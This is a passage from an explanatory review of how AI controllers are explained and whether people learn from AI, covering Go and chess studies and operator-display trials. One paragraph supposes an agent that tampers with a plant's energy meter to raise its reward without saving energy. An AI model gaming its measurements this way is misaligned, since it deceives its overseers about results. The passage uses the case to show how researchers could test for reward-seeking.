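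Raters slightly preferred the answers about purpose and the answers about influences to the answers about alternative situations (by 0.09 and 0.10 in the statistical model). However, they judged that 73 per cent of the answers mixed at least two kinds. Regardless of which kind the writers had been asked for, the best predictor of an answer's quality score was how far raters thought it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. This was also the best predictor of whether they thought the answer helped them judge when to trust the car.

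Telling half the writers that the car was self-driving made no detectable difference to the ratings. People also mentioned purposes without being asked, and 38 per cent of the plain descriptions contained phrases such as "in order to" or "waited to".

The study is good evidence that people like explanations that mention goals, at least for driving, which most of the participants knew well. The details call for more caution because the same people judged both a text's quality and its purpose content, so someone who liked a text may have been more generous on both. In the fourth task, writers also had to suggest changes to the situation instead of giving an explanation, and some struggled to think of any. Gyevnar and colleagues review earlier experiments with simple algorithms, including one that only decided whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. Those experiments found that people preferred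 explanations of the form "if this had been different".

The ratings can't show whether the explanations were true, because the cars were animations and the writers guessed at reasons from what they saw. One writer's explanation, that the car stopped to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe, was rated 4.8 out of 5. It would have been just as satisfying if a real car had stopped because its software misclassified the crossing as a wall. Gyevnar and colleagues say their measures are subjective and leave open whether purpose explanations help people predict what a car will do. They also warn that a company could describe its car as if it were a person to draw attention away from the company's own responsibility for an accident.

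### Purposes that fit the behaviour and are false

Suppose the cooling plant is near some houses, in a place where the nights are always below 8 °C and the days are always warmer. A language model is given the records and answers that the controller keeps the chillers off at night so that the neighbours can sleep. This explanation is short, plausible and consistent with every hour in the records, but it is wrong, because the tree uses neither the time of day nor any information about neighbours. The chillers will start on the first warm night, and anyone who believed the explanation will have had no reason to warn the neighbours.

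Zerilli discusses a more serious case, in which a model uses prisoners' age and criminal history to predict whether they will reoffend. Race is not an input, but both inputs are correlated with it in the data. An explanation that cites race might therefore predict the scores accurately while being wrong about how the model calculates them. Zerilli considers such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it draws attention to a real pattern in the results. That view is reasonable for someone challenging the scores as unfair, but the explanation would mislead an engineer who tried to fix the problem by removing race from the inputs.

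Both explanations predict well only because night coincides with cold at the plant and race correlates with criminal history in the data. A better test separates the correlated factors, for example by giving the controller a simulated warm night or cold afternoon.

Training maximises reward, but that does not show that a learned controller wants reward, though this is a common purpose explanation. The finished cooling tree has no input for reward, and would output the same actions if the engineers doubled the penalties or deleted them. The reward explains why training kept this tree and discarded others, which answers the third question in the table at the start, but it does not show that the tree has any goal.

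A controller trained by Q-learning chooses the action with the highest estimated future reward, so the claim looks more plausible for it. But those estimates come from rewards during training. If the engineers changed the reward without retraining the controller, its estimates and actions would stay the same.

A very capable agent might still learn how its reward is calculated and act to increase it. To show this, researchers would need evidence from situations where a higher reward doesn't mean the task was done better. Suppose an agent that understands its plant could lower the plant's recorded energy use by tampering with the meter. This would raise its reward without saving energy, so the agent would have a reason to do it if it aimed for reward, but not if it aimed to save energy. The tampering would have to be of a kind that was never rewarded in training, because otherwise the agent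 might just be repeating a reinforced action.

### Testing a hypothesis about purpose

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, developed a way to check purposes against an agent's behaviour. A *policy graph* is a map of what the agent does, made without looking inside it. Software watches the agent, sorts the situations into a limited number of states, and counts how often the agent takes each action in each state and what happens next. A person then suggests a goal, such as reaching a certain kind of state and taking a certain action there. The software calculates the probability that the agent will do this from any given state:

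intention(s) = sum over all paths from s of [ P(path) × P(goal action at the end of the path) ]

Suppose an opaque network runs the cooling plant, and someone suggests that it aims to switch the chillers off once the weather is cold enough. At eight in the evening, it is 9 °C and one chiller is running. In the records, the temperature falls below 8 °C within an hour 70 per cent of the time. When it does, the network switches the chiller off in nine cases out of ten and leaves it on all night in the tenth. When it does not, the network still reaches the goal later that night half the time. The intention, meaning the probability that the network reaches the goal from this state, is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

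The user also sets a threshold, such as 0.5, below which the software will not attribute the goal to the agent. Two measures show the effect of this choice: how much of the time the agent has at least one attributed goal, and how often it goes on to achieve the goals attributed to it. A lower threshold explains more of the behaviour, but more of the explanations turn out wrong.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents make onion soup together. The agents put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, and only the delivery earns points. The researchers observed 1,500 games for each graph and tested goals such as putting an onion in a pot and serving soup. In a small kitchen, one agent of each trained pair mostly cooked and the other mostly served. Putting onions in the pot was a useful goal for explaining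 the cooks' behavior, although training had never rewarded it directly.

The graphs also revealed odd behaviour. In one state, an agent stood with a dish in front of a finished pot but had only a 50.5 per cent chance of serving the soup. The researchers traced this to its partner, which was close enough to the dishes to pick one up. If the partner picked up a dish and found no soup to collect, it got stuck holding the dish and stopped cooking. The first agent therefore often left the soup for its partner. A person watching a few games might have mistaken this for random error.

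Every number comes from counted observations, so anyone can check an explanation against the record. But the method tests only the goals that people suggest, and it can't be used to reason about actions that were never observed. The researchers did not test whether the explanations help people. They accept that attributing intentions to an opaque agent can be dangerous, because some agents may not have any.

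A policy graph may also give a high probability to a side effect. Starting a chiller always adds to its wear, so the graph would give a high score to the goal of wearing out the chillers. Because a graph records only behaviour, the energy team's controller and the wear team's controller would produce the same graph in the same weather. To tell the controllers apart, an engineer would need the training records or the separate value estimates for energy and wear that reward decomposition provides.

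Another weakness is that a high intention value may mean that the agent is working towards the goal, or just that the goal is easy to reach. In the evening example, the falling temperature makes the goal much easier to reach. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, proposes comparing the value with the highest one that any choice of actions could achieve. Suppose that when the temperature does not fall within the hour, it falls later that night in 60 per cent of cases. A controller that always switched the chiller off in time would then score 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. The network's 0.78 is close to this, so the network does seem to be acting towards the goal. A network that scored 0.2 when 0.88 was possible would not be, but it might be if warm weather had reduced the maximum to 0.22.

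The comparison is part of a plan to explain agents that pursue several goals at once. Montese describes a self-driving car that brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in during a lane change. A full explanation would mention that the car was trying to change lanes and stay safe, and that it put safety first when it could no longer do both. Montese intends to work out such priorities from an agent's choices, and to map which goals help, hinder or do not affect one another. The three-page outline describes work in progress and reports no results for this part. The method will also need records in which the goals conflict. At the cooling plant, saving energy and sparing the chillers favour the same action in every state, so the priority between them could not be worked out from the plant's records.

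## Do people learn from AI systems, and does seeing the reasoning help?

People can like an explanation of a controller's actions, and even predict its next action, without getting better at the job themselves. To test whether people have learned from an AI, researchers need a record of people's decisions before and after exposure to it, a way to score those decisions, and a period in which people work without it. Most of the evidence comes from professional Go and chess because all three are routinely available there and rarely available in industrial plants.

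### What board games can and cannot show

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Tournaments record every move. Programs now play much better than any person, so they can estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances. Players may not consult a program during a match, so their moves show how well they play without help from one.

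Operators work under harder conditions than Go players. They see only a limited set of sensor readings, while Go players see the whole board. The rules of Go are the same everywhere, but a lesson from one cooling plant may fail at another with different pumps. A player can set up a position from yesterday's game and freely try twenty other moves, whereas an operator needs a good simulator to do this. Operators also have to balance energy, wear and safety, while a player has a single aim. Professional players study for years, and few technicians have that much time. If people can't learn from AI in Go, they will probably struggle in a control room, but success in Go is weaker evidence that operators could do the same.

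### Before and after Leela Zero

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Professionals could study AlphaGo's moves, including 50 games it played against itself, but they could not see how it compared the alternatives. Leela Zero, an open-source program that anyone could run, came out on 25 October 2017. With tools such as Lizzie, players could load any position and see the moves the program was evaluating, its estimate of the chance of winning after each one, and the continuation it predicted. They could also try a move of their own and see how far the estimate fell.

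Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used the gap between the two dates to study what kind of access helps people learn. They analysed about 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. In each position, they had Leela Zero choose a move, then used its estimates to compare that move with the player's:

gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move)

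V is the estimated chance of winning. If the program's move leaves a 54 per cent chance and the player's move leaves 51 per cent, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was 3.49 points, higher than the median of 1.68 because a minority of bad mistakes pulled up the average.

The gap hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory. It narrowed clearly after Leela Zero came out, but only in the first 50 moves of a game. The players showed no visible improvement from move 51 to move 140, although this stretch includes the part of the game where their moves lost the most. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that middle-game positions may be too complex and too different from one another for players to find new principles in them.

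The researchers compared players who were doing military service when the programs appeared, and had no access to them for at least six months, with players who were not serving. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and professionals on a base had little time for Go and no powerful computer. The table gives the change in the gap for players with access minus the change for those without it, so a negative number means that players with access improved more.

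| Period, compared with the time before AlphaGo | What players could study | Extra change in the gap (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 | AlphaGo's moves | −0.076 | 0.133 |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | Open programs with evaluations | −0.278 | 0.094 |

Each player makes 25 of the first 50 moves, so if the improvement of 0.278 points per move simply adds up, a player with access would be about 7 points better off by move 50. The researchers also checked whether military service itself makes people play worse, and found no clear effect among players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo (0.081 points, standard error 0.090).

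The published version, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that professionals learned to decide like AI after they could observe its reasoning, not just its actions.

### Was it the reasoning or the practice?

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because Leela Zero gave players evaluations and unlimited practice at the same time. AlphaGo's published games covered only the positions that came up in them, while Leela Zero could respond to any position, including one where a player had gone wrong. Players could have practised against Leela Zero for thousands of hours even if it had displayed only its best move, with no estimates or continuations. Nobody can tell from these records whether they would have improved less.

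The comparison with soldiers doesn't separate the two explanations, since soldiers had neither the evaluations nor the practice. It doesn't even show that the open programs helped more than AlphaGo's moves did, because the estimate for the first period is too imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to +0.18, which includes the −0.278 found for the second period. The timing is better evidence that the open programs helped more, since the improvement among all the professionals followed the second date rather than the first.

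Part of the later improvement could also be a delayed effect of AlphaGo's games, since players need time to absorb new ideas. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) dates the first public release of a strong AI program for Go to February 2017, when an earlier program called Leela came out. If professionals were already using Leela, they had more than AlphaGo's moves to study for eight of the 19 months in which they barely improved.

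The two papers also disagree about whether the programs explain anything, though they describe much the same displays. Shin, Kim and Kim count the estimates and continuations as the program's reasoning, while Choi and colleagues write that "AI does not explain". An expected continuation shows what would happen after a move, and an estimate shows how good the result would be. An engineer can get similar information about a cooling controller by comparing the values of its actions or simulating an alternative. If the displays helped, they did so by showing the consequences of moves, because they don't give a principle, such as when to stop defending a corner, or show what in the network produced the estimate.

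An experiment could settle whether seeing the reasoning helps people learn. Students would study the same positions for the same number of hours, but half would see only the best move, while the other half would also see the estimates and continuations. Researchers would then test everyone on new positions.

### Did players understand or memorise?

Another concern is that the study measured players' moves using Leela Zero, the same program they learned from. A player who copied its habits would appear to improve even if those habits were no better than the old ones. Shin, Kim and Kim checked their measure against game results and found that winners had a slightly smaller average gap than losers (3.43 against 3.88). They also examined a match in which a 13-year-old professional had used a program, as she later confessed. Her average gap over the opening was 1.02 in that match and 2.35 in her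 others. The measure therefore tracks good play, though its link with winning is weak.

Two of the three researchers then joined a larger study, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023). It used a different program, KataGo, to score 5.8 million moves that professionals made from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose markedly after 2016 and 2017. After such a long flat period, the rise is unlikely to be just the professionals' usual rate of improvement. The study treats AlphaGo and the open programs as one event, so it can't help determine which of them mattered.

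The researchers also looked for the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game in their records. After 2017, players made this move earlier in the game. New moves had previously scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the study's quality index. The gap then narrowed to 0.09 points, because familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11. Players may have improved by exploring more, as the paper's title suggests, or they may have explored more because they had become better at judging unfamiliar positions.

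The dullest explanation is that players memorised the program's openings. The study tested this in several ways:

- About 60 per cent of players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves rose as well.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had left every recorded sequence, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players' replies improved even when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's choice.
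- Players left known sequences earlier even when the new move was not the one KataGo would have chosen.

The first test is the weakest, since a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be its second choice, or another program's first. The third is more persuasive. A memorised sequence doesn't help once the opponent departs from it, but these players still found better replies than professionals used to. They had therefore learned something they could apply to new positions, whether or not they could put it into words.

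### Better openings, but fewer of them

Over centuries, Go players have developed standard corner sequences, called *joseki*, that are meant to leave both sides with equal chances. Choi and colleagues studied how professionals changed these sequences between 2003 and 2021. They counted the first eight alternating moves in a corner as one pattern and found about 81,000 different patterns in nearly 70,000 games.

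Once programs were available, players quickly abandoned patterns that had been popular for years. The new favourite had almost never appeared before, and soon accounted for 18.7 per cent of all the patterns played. By the program's estimates, the newly popular patterns also kept the two sides closer to equal, which is the purpose of joseki. During matches, players spent less time on these opening moves and more on the later stages, as you would expect if they had worked out the openings beforehand.

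Learning from the programs also reduced variety. The four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total for about 15 years, then rose to 37 per cent. If the programs misjudge one of these patterns, a large part of the profession will now make the same mistake. Operators who had all learned from one cooling controller would face the same risk.

The best players changed their play the most. In 2021, the ten leading patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think that because the programs give no reasons, only very skilled players can work out why a move is good and how to follow it up. That is plausible, but the figures measure only how often players adopted the patterns, and the top players may have understood them better or just studied them for longer. The study also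 has no comparison group without access to AI, and relies instead on how stable the patterns had been beforehand.

### What professionals can put into words

Interviews with Go professionals suggest that even top players learn from AI without being able to state the principles behind its moves. Michelle Kim interviewed several professionals for *MIT Technology Review* in February 2026, and a forum thread opened by Matovic (2026) quotes parts of the article. One leading player said that learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than about developing "a gut feeling". Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University in South Korea, said that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the programs' moves. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, compared the new way of playing to copying from an answer key.

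It is hard to judge how much of this is copying. According to dig.watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals train every day by reproducing KataGo's suggested moves, and the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as the AI more than 37 per cent of the time. A keen amateur commenting on Karlsson's blog disputes that strong players merely copy the programs, citing Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, who works through many variations on video and relates them to similar positions from his own experience.

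These are a few people's impressions, and experts are often poor at describing their own skills, but the impressions fit the match records well. Professionals play better than they did before 2016, even in positions they could not have memorised, yet they cannot say what rule they are following. This suggests that examples and feedback can sometimes teach people what a system has found before anyone has put it into words. Such intuition is less useful for checking a controller, because an auditor who only senses that a rule is wrong still has to persuade somebody else.

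Much of the skill of Go programs has not passed to even the best players who learn from them. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo became the first professional to win an official game against KataGo, Cheon (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, but he started with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He had lost the first game of the match and went on to win the third, Kwon (2026) reported in the same newspaper.

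### Teaching grandmasters from inside AlphaZero

Go players learned from what the programs displayed. Another approach is to look inside the network for knowledge that people lack and then teach it to them, much as Chris Olah imagined with microscope AI. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built after AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its network still represented many concepts that human players use.

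Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people do not use. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves, because any idea that decides between those moves is likely to be advanced.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. In each position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and some worse ones that it had considered. For every step of each continuation they recorded the activations, the numbers that the network's units output. They then looked for a direction, a list of weights v that gives the preferred continuation at least as high a score as the worse one at every step:

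minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step t of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ for those of the worse one. Suppose there were only three units and one step, with activations of (2, 5, 1) for the preferred continuation and (2, 3, 4) for the other. The direction (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 5 and 3, so it meets the condition using only the second unit. Minimising the sum favours directions like this, which ignore most of the units. (The calculation also has to rule out a list made up entirely of zeros, which would meet every condition and mean nothing.)

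This is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably because any solution that small changes can't improve is also the best overall. But several directions may satisfy the conditions. In the example, (0, 0, −1) also works, with scores of −1 and −4. To rule out some of these directions, the researchers compared the preferred continuation with worse ones that branched off at different points.

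Most of the directions they found were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters:

1. *Can another player learn it?* For each direction, the researchers collected positions where the same idea seemed to guide AlphaZero's plan. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
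2. *Is it new?* They tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in the network's activations, first using AlphaZero's games and then using human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters. The second filter shows that an idea is unusual in human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, which doesn't prove that no grandmaster has ever thought of it.

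The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
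| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The extra move helps because the pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and get the better game, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn's advance. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

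The grandmasters saw examples, but nobody told them what the examples had in common. Schut and colleagues say that describing the concepts in words would probably oversimplify them. Like the Go professionals, the grandmasters seem to have learned something useful without anyone stating a principle.

### How much the chess study proves

All four grandmasters improved, which is encouraging, but the study reports no comparison group, so several things besides the concepts could explain the improvement. For example, the first round may have taught the players to expect strange, slow moves, which they could then have looked for in the last round without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they doubt that players of this standard would be easily influenced. When they trained the weaker version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions from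 AlphaZero's games for comparison, and it learned less from those. The natural test for people would have been to give some grandmasters the same random positions.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the published standard error implies. After the lesson, the players did better on eight of the 13 concepts tested, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but the results vary too much between concepts for the error to be that small. If the concepts are treated as 13 separate results, the standard error must be at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation.

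The researchers call the study a proof of concept. It tested the grandmasters on puzzles rather than in games, so it doesn't show that they would win more often. It also had no group that saw only AlphaZero's best move, so, like the Go studies, it cannot show how much the longer continuations helped. The researchers suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. Go players have been able to do the same with open programs since 2017.

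Other chess networks may be harder to learn from. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 per cent. This fits Olah's guess that a very capable network's concepts would become alien to people. It could also mean that the deeper layers no longer use these concepts because they are already selecting a move.

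### Learning from plants and vehicles

Comparable evidence from physical systems is hard to find. Google's operators and the Berkeley laboratory's staff both learned from their controllers, but neither organisation reported how well its staff could run a plant unaided. This may not matter much at Berkeley, because the rules the staff wrote run automatically and will keep saving energy even if people forget the reasons for them.

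Engineers who train controllers for air flow hope to learn physics from them. A policy that reduces drag may be using a physical mechanism that nobody has described, and studying the policy might reveal it. An expert in fluid dynamics could probably think of a plausible mechanism for any policy that worked, so the explanation needs to be tested. One test is to write a simple controller by hand, based only on the supposed mechanism, and run it at a different flight speed. If the learned policy cuts drag by 10 per cent and the handwritten one by 8, the engineers have understood most of what matters. If the handwritten one achieves nothing, their explanation is wrong or leaves out something essential.

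There is even less evidence about what people retain once they stop using the AI. Go professionals play their matches without a program but go back to training with one soon afterwards, so their results don't show how long the improvement lasts without it. Schut and colleagues report no test of the grandmasters weeks or months after the lesson. Military service could also provide some evidence of how quickly the improvement fades. Shin, Kim and Kim studied players who were already serving when the programs arrived, but this question calls for players who trained with the programs for a few years and then enlisted.

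Researchers would have to run their own experiment to test whether operators learn from a controller. They could train three groups on a simulated cooling plant for the same number of hours, which would remove the main weakness of the Go studies. One group would practise without the controller, another would see the controller's actions, and the third would also see its estimates of energy use and the risk of overheating. Everyone would then run the plant without the controller, once the following week and again three months later.

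The test should include situations where the usual action is wrong. In the eight o'clock example, the controller starts one chiller because of the risk of overheating an hour later. On a public holiday, the load falls after eight instead of rising. If this removes the risk and nothing else changes, free cooling scores −6.4 over the two hours and starting the chiller scores −9.6. An operator who has memorised the action will start the chiller anyway, but one who has learned the reason will leave it off. The second operator will start it only when the chance of overheating is above about 9 per cent, where the two choices score the same.

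## Do explanations help professional operators do their work?

Most operators always work with the controller switched on, usually while doing several other things, and they have to notice when it is about to go wrong. An explanation that helps a trainee who has plenty of time may hinder an operator who has half a minute to decide. Researchers have tested this with nuclear operators, ships' navigators and air traffic controllers, mostly by changing what appears on their screens.

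Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. For example, a technician who has watched the cooling controller make 5,000 sensible choices has little reason to examine the next one closely.

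### Three levels of transparency

Many designers of these displays follow a model that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 for military systems, called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT). It has three levels, which *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) sets out briefly. At eight o'clock in the cooling plant, they might look like this:

1. *The current plan.* The controller is starting one chiller to prevent overheating at the lowest cost.
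2. *The reasons.* It is 18 °C outside, the load is 60 per cent, and both usually rise after eight.
3. *The predicted outcome.* The room should stay cool. With free cooling, it would have a one-in-four chance of overheating at nine.

The levels are cumulative, so a display at the third level shows all three kinds of information. The levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness, which are knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The model therefore predicts that each added level will make operators more aware of what the system is doing, and so better at deciding when to rely on it.

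Explanations give operators more to read. If it takes ten seconds to read the reasons for a decision and the system makes 30 decisions an hour, the operator spends five minutes of every hour reading. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that leaving out the reasons could also add work, because an operator who can't see them may have to work them out from other readings. Whether a fuller display takes more attention or less probably depends on how well designers fit it into the screens that operators already watch.

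The evidence for the model itself is thin. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed the experiments that the model's developers and others had run to validate it. Task performance only sometimes improved from one level to the next. The effects on workload were mostly weak, and those on situation awareness were small or absent. The same information also appeared at different levels in different displays, even ones from the same laboratory, so two experiments on "level 2" may have tested different things.

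### Nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three of the most realistic tests, in which licensed crews operated simulators that reproduce a whole nuclear power plant.

The first two concerned small automatic devices scattered throughout a plant. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning explain what these do:

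- Interlocks block an action when it would be dangerous.
- Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature, pressure and power.
- Limitations keep readings within their normal operating values.
- Protections keep them within safety limits.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

An operator can easily overlook such devices. Suppose a pump won't start because an interlock is blocking it until a valve opens. If the screen shows only that the pump is off, the crew may spend several minutes looking for a fault in the pump. A transparent display would show that the interlock is active, and perhaps which condition must be met to release it. In both experiments, displays that showed what the devices were doing appeared to improve human performance.

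In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and so took control of the plant. Dedicated displays represented it as an agent, but this time the benefit did not appear. The displays may even have hindered the operators. According to Skraaning and colleagues, a 2009 experiment, which seems to be this one, showed that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

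The 2009 experiment was unusually complicated. The automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power and did the basic monitoring, while the operators stepped in when something failed. They had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant. The researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios.

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending transparency from components to agents. That is sensible advice, but the agent differed from the components in more than the scope of its automation. Operators already knew the components, whereas the agent was new to them and had its own displays. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

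Transparency may also have made little difference because the operators usually knew what the automation was doing already. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 data for moments when operators had lost track of it. They found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the operators had kept track, and did not find the loss of performance they had expected.

### Hidden automation on the Boeing 737 MAX

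Leaving automation hidden can be far more dangerous than giving people too much information. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which made it easier to raise the nose too steeply. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

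In the fatal crashes of Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a faulty sensor activated MCAS when it was not needed. The pilots fought a system they could not see. Skraaning and colleagues recount that Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight crew's manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Its engineers had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but later merged it with another system's warning.

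MCAS was not a learned controller, and its rule could be explained in one sentence. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) stresses that MCAS worked as its designers intended and failed because its input was wrong. Even a readable rule doesn't help an operator who doesn't know that it exists or that it is active.

*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* calls the case a catastrophic failure of transparency. It was also an engineering failure, because comparing several sensors might have prevented the false activations. Still, pilots and drivers don't necessarily need to see everything that automation does. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects skids and saves thousands of lives a year, and few drivers would benefit from an explanation in the middle of a bend.

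### Ships that avoid collisions

Engineers are developing ships that can steer around other traffic by themselves while a navigator supervises from the bridge or from land. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of transparency for this job. The researchers showed 34 navigators what an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings was doing in 16 traffic situations, half simple and half complex.

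The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed navigators of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. According to the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers prepared the displays by first observing and interviewing 11 navigators to find out what information people need to avoid collisions, then working through designs with five.

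More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. It also offset the loss of awareness that complex traffic otherwise caused. But when the display included the system's reasoning, navigators took longer to work out its decisions and planned actions.

This is the clearest evidence that seeing reasons can improve professionals' awareness, but also that it slows them down. The extra time is probably worth it on the open sea, where a navigator may have many minutes before two ships come close, but it may not be in a crowded harbour. The paper advises care in time-critical uses.

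However, the navigators were asked to interpret the display, not to take over from the system. Some of the gain in awareness is to be expected, because people who can see the system's reasoning will be better at answering questions about it. To test whether the navigators were better supervisors, the study would have had to include some bad manoeuvres and count how many they stopped.

### Advice in the controller's own style

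Air traffic controllers have less time and stronger habits than navigators. When two aircraft are on course to pass too close together, a controller can turn either one left or right, or change its altitude, and experienced controllers often prefer different solutions. The European project MAHALO tested two ways to make an AI adviser easier to work with. One was to explain its advice, and the other was to give advice similar to what the controller would have done, which the project called conformance.

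*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the trials, in which 34 air traffic controllers took part. The results cover 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, because the data for the other two contained errors. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and advised them on conflicts.

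The advice came in three styles. *Personal* advice followed the controller's own earlier solutions, *group* advice followed those of the controllers as a group, and *optimal* advice was designed to keep aircraft safely apart with little detour, regardless of the controllers' preferences. The advice appeared on one of three displays. The first showed a line for the recommended heading, the second added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict, and the third added a text explanation that included the intended distance between the aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations of style and display in each of two traffic scenarios.

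The fuller displays had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and response time. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they could see more. The style of the advice had inconsistent effects. The table shows how controllers rated their agreement with the advice.

| Trial and scenario | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
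|---|---|---|
| Italy, first | Optimal | Personal and group |
| Italy, second | No clear overall difference | No clear overall difference |
| Sweden, first | Personal and optimal | Group |
| Sweden, second | Personal and group | Optimal |

In the first Italian scenario, controllers even changed the personal advice more than the optimal advice, altering the distance between the aircraft by an average of 1.62 nautical miles compared with 0.54. The personal advice was based on the controllers' own past decisions, so they must have been inconsistent or the advice must have imitated them badly, and both seem to be true. Most controllers had not solved the same conflict in the same way each time, and the researchers had only six solutions per conflict to work out a personal style from.

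An earlier project, MUFASA, avoided the problem of imitation by disguising recordings of controllers' own solutions as advice. Westin and colleagues report that its 16 controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded to it faster. A good match with a controller's own solutions therefore seems to increase acceptance, but this doesn't show that the accepted advice was better.

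The optimal advice also aimed for different separations between aircraft in the two countries, about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Westin and colleagues therefore split the controllers at each site into two halves by how close their usual separation was to the optimal advice. The closer half generally responded as well or better when the display showed more, while the other half tended to respond worse.

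This plausibly explains the lack of an overall effect, because the two reactions would cancel out. A controller who normally leaves 7 miles and reads that the advice aims for 10.5 has a specific reason to disagree. But the researchers chose this comparison after noticing a pattern in the data, and the groups had only nine or seven members. Seven measures, three displays and four combinations of site and scenario make 84 comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance. The researchers found 11 significant differences, one of them in the opposite direction. The pattern is probably real, but it needs a trial designed to test it.

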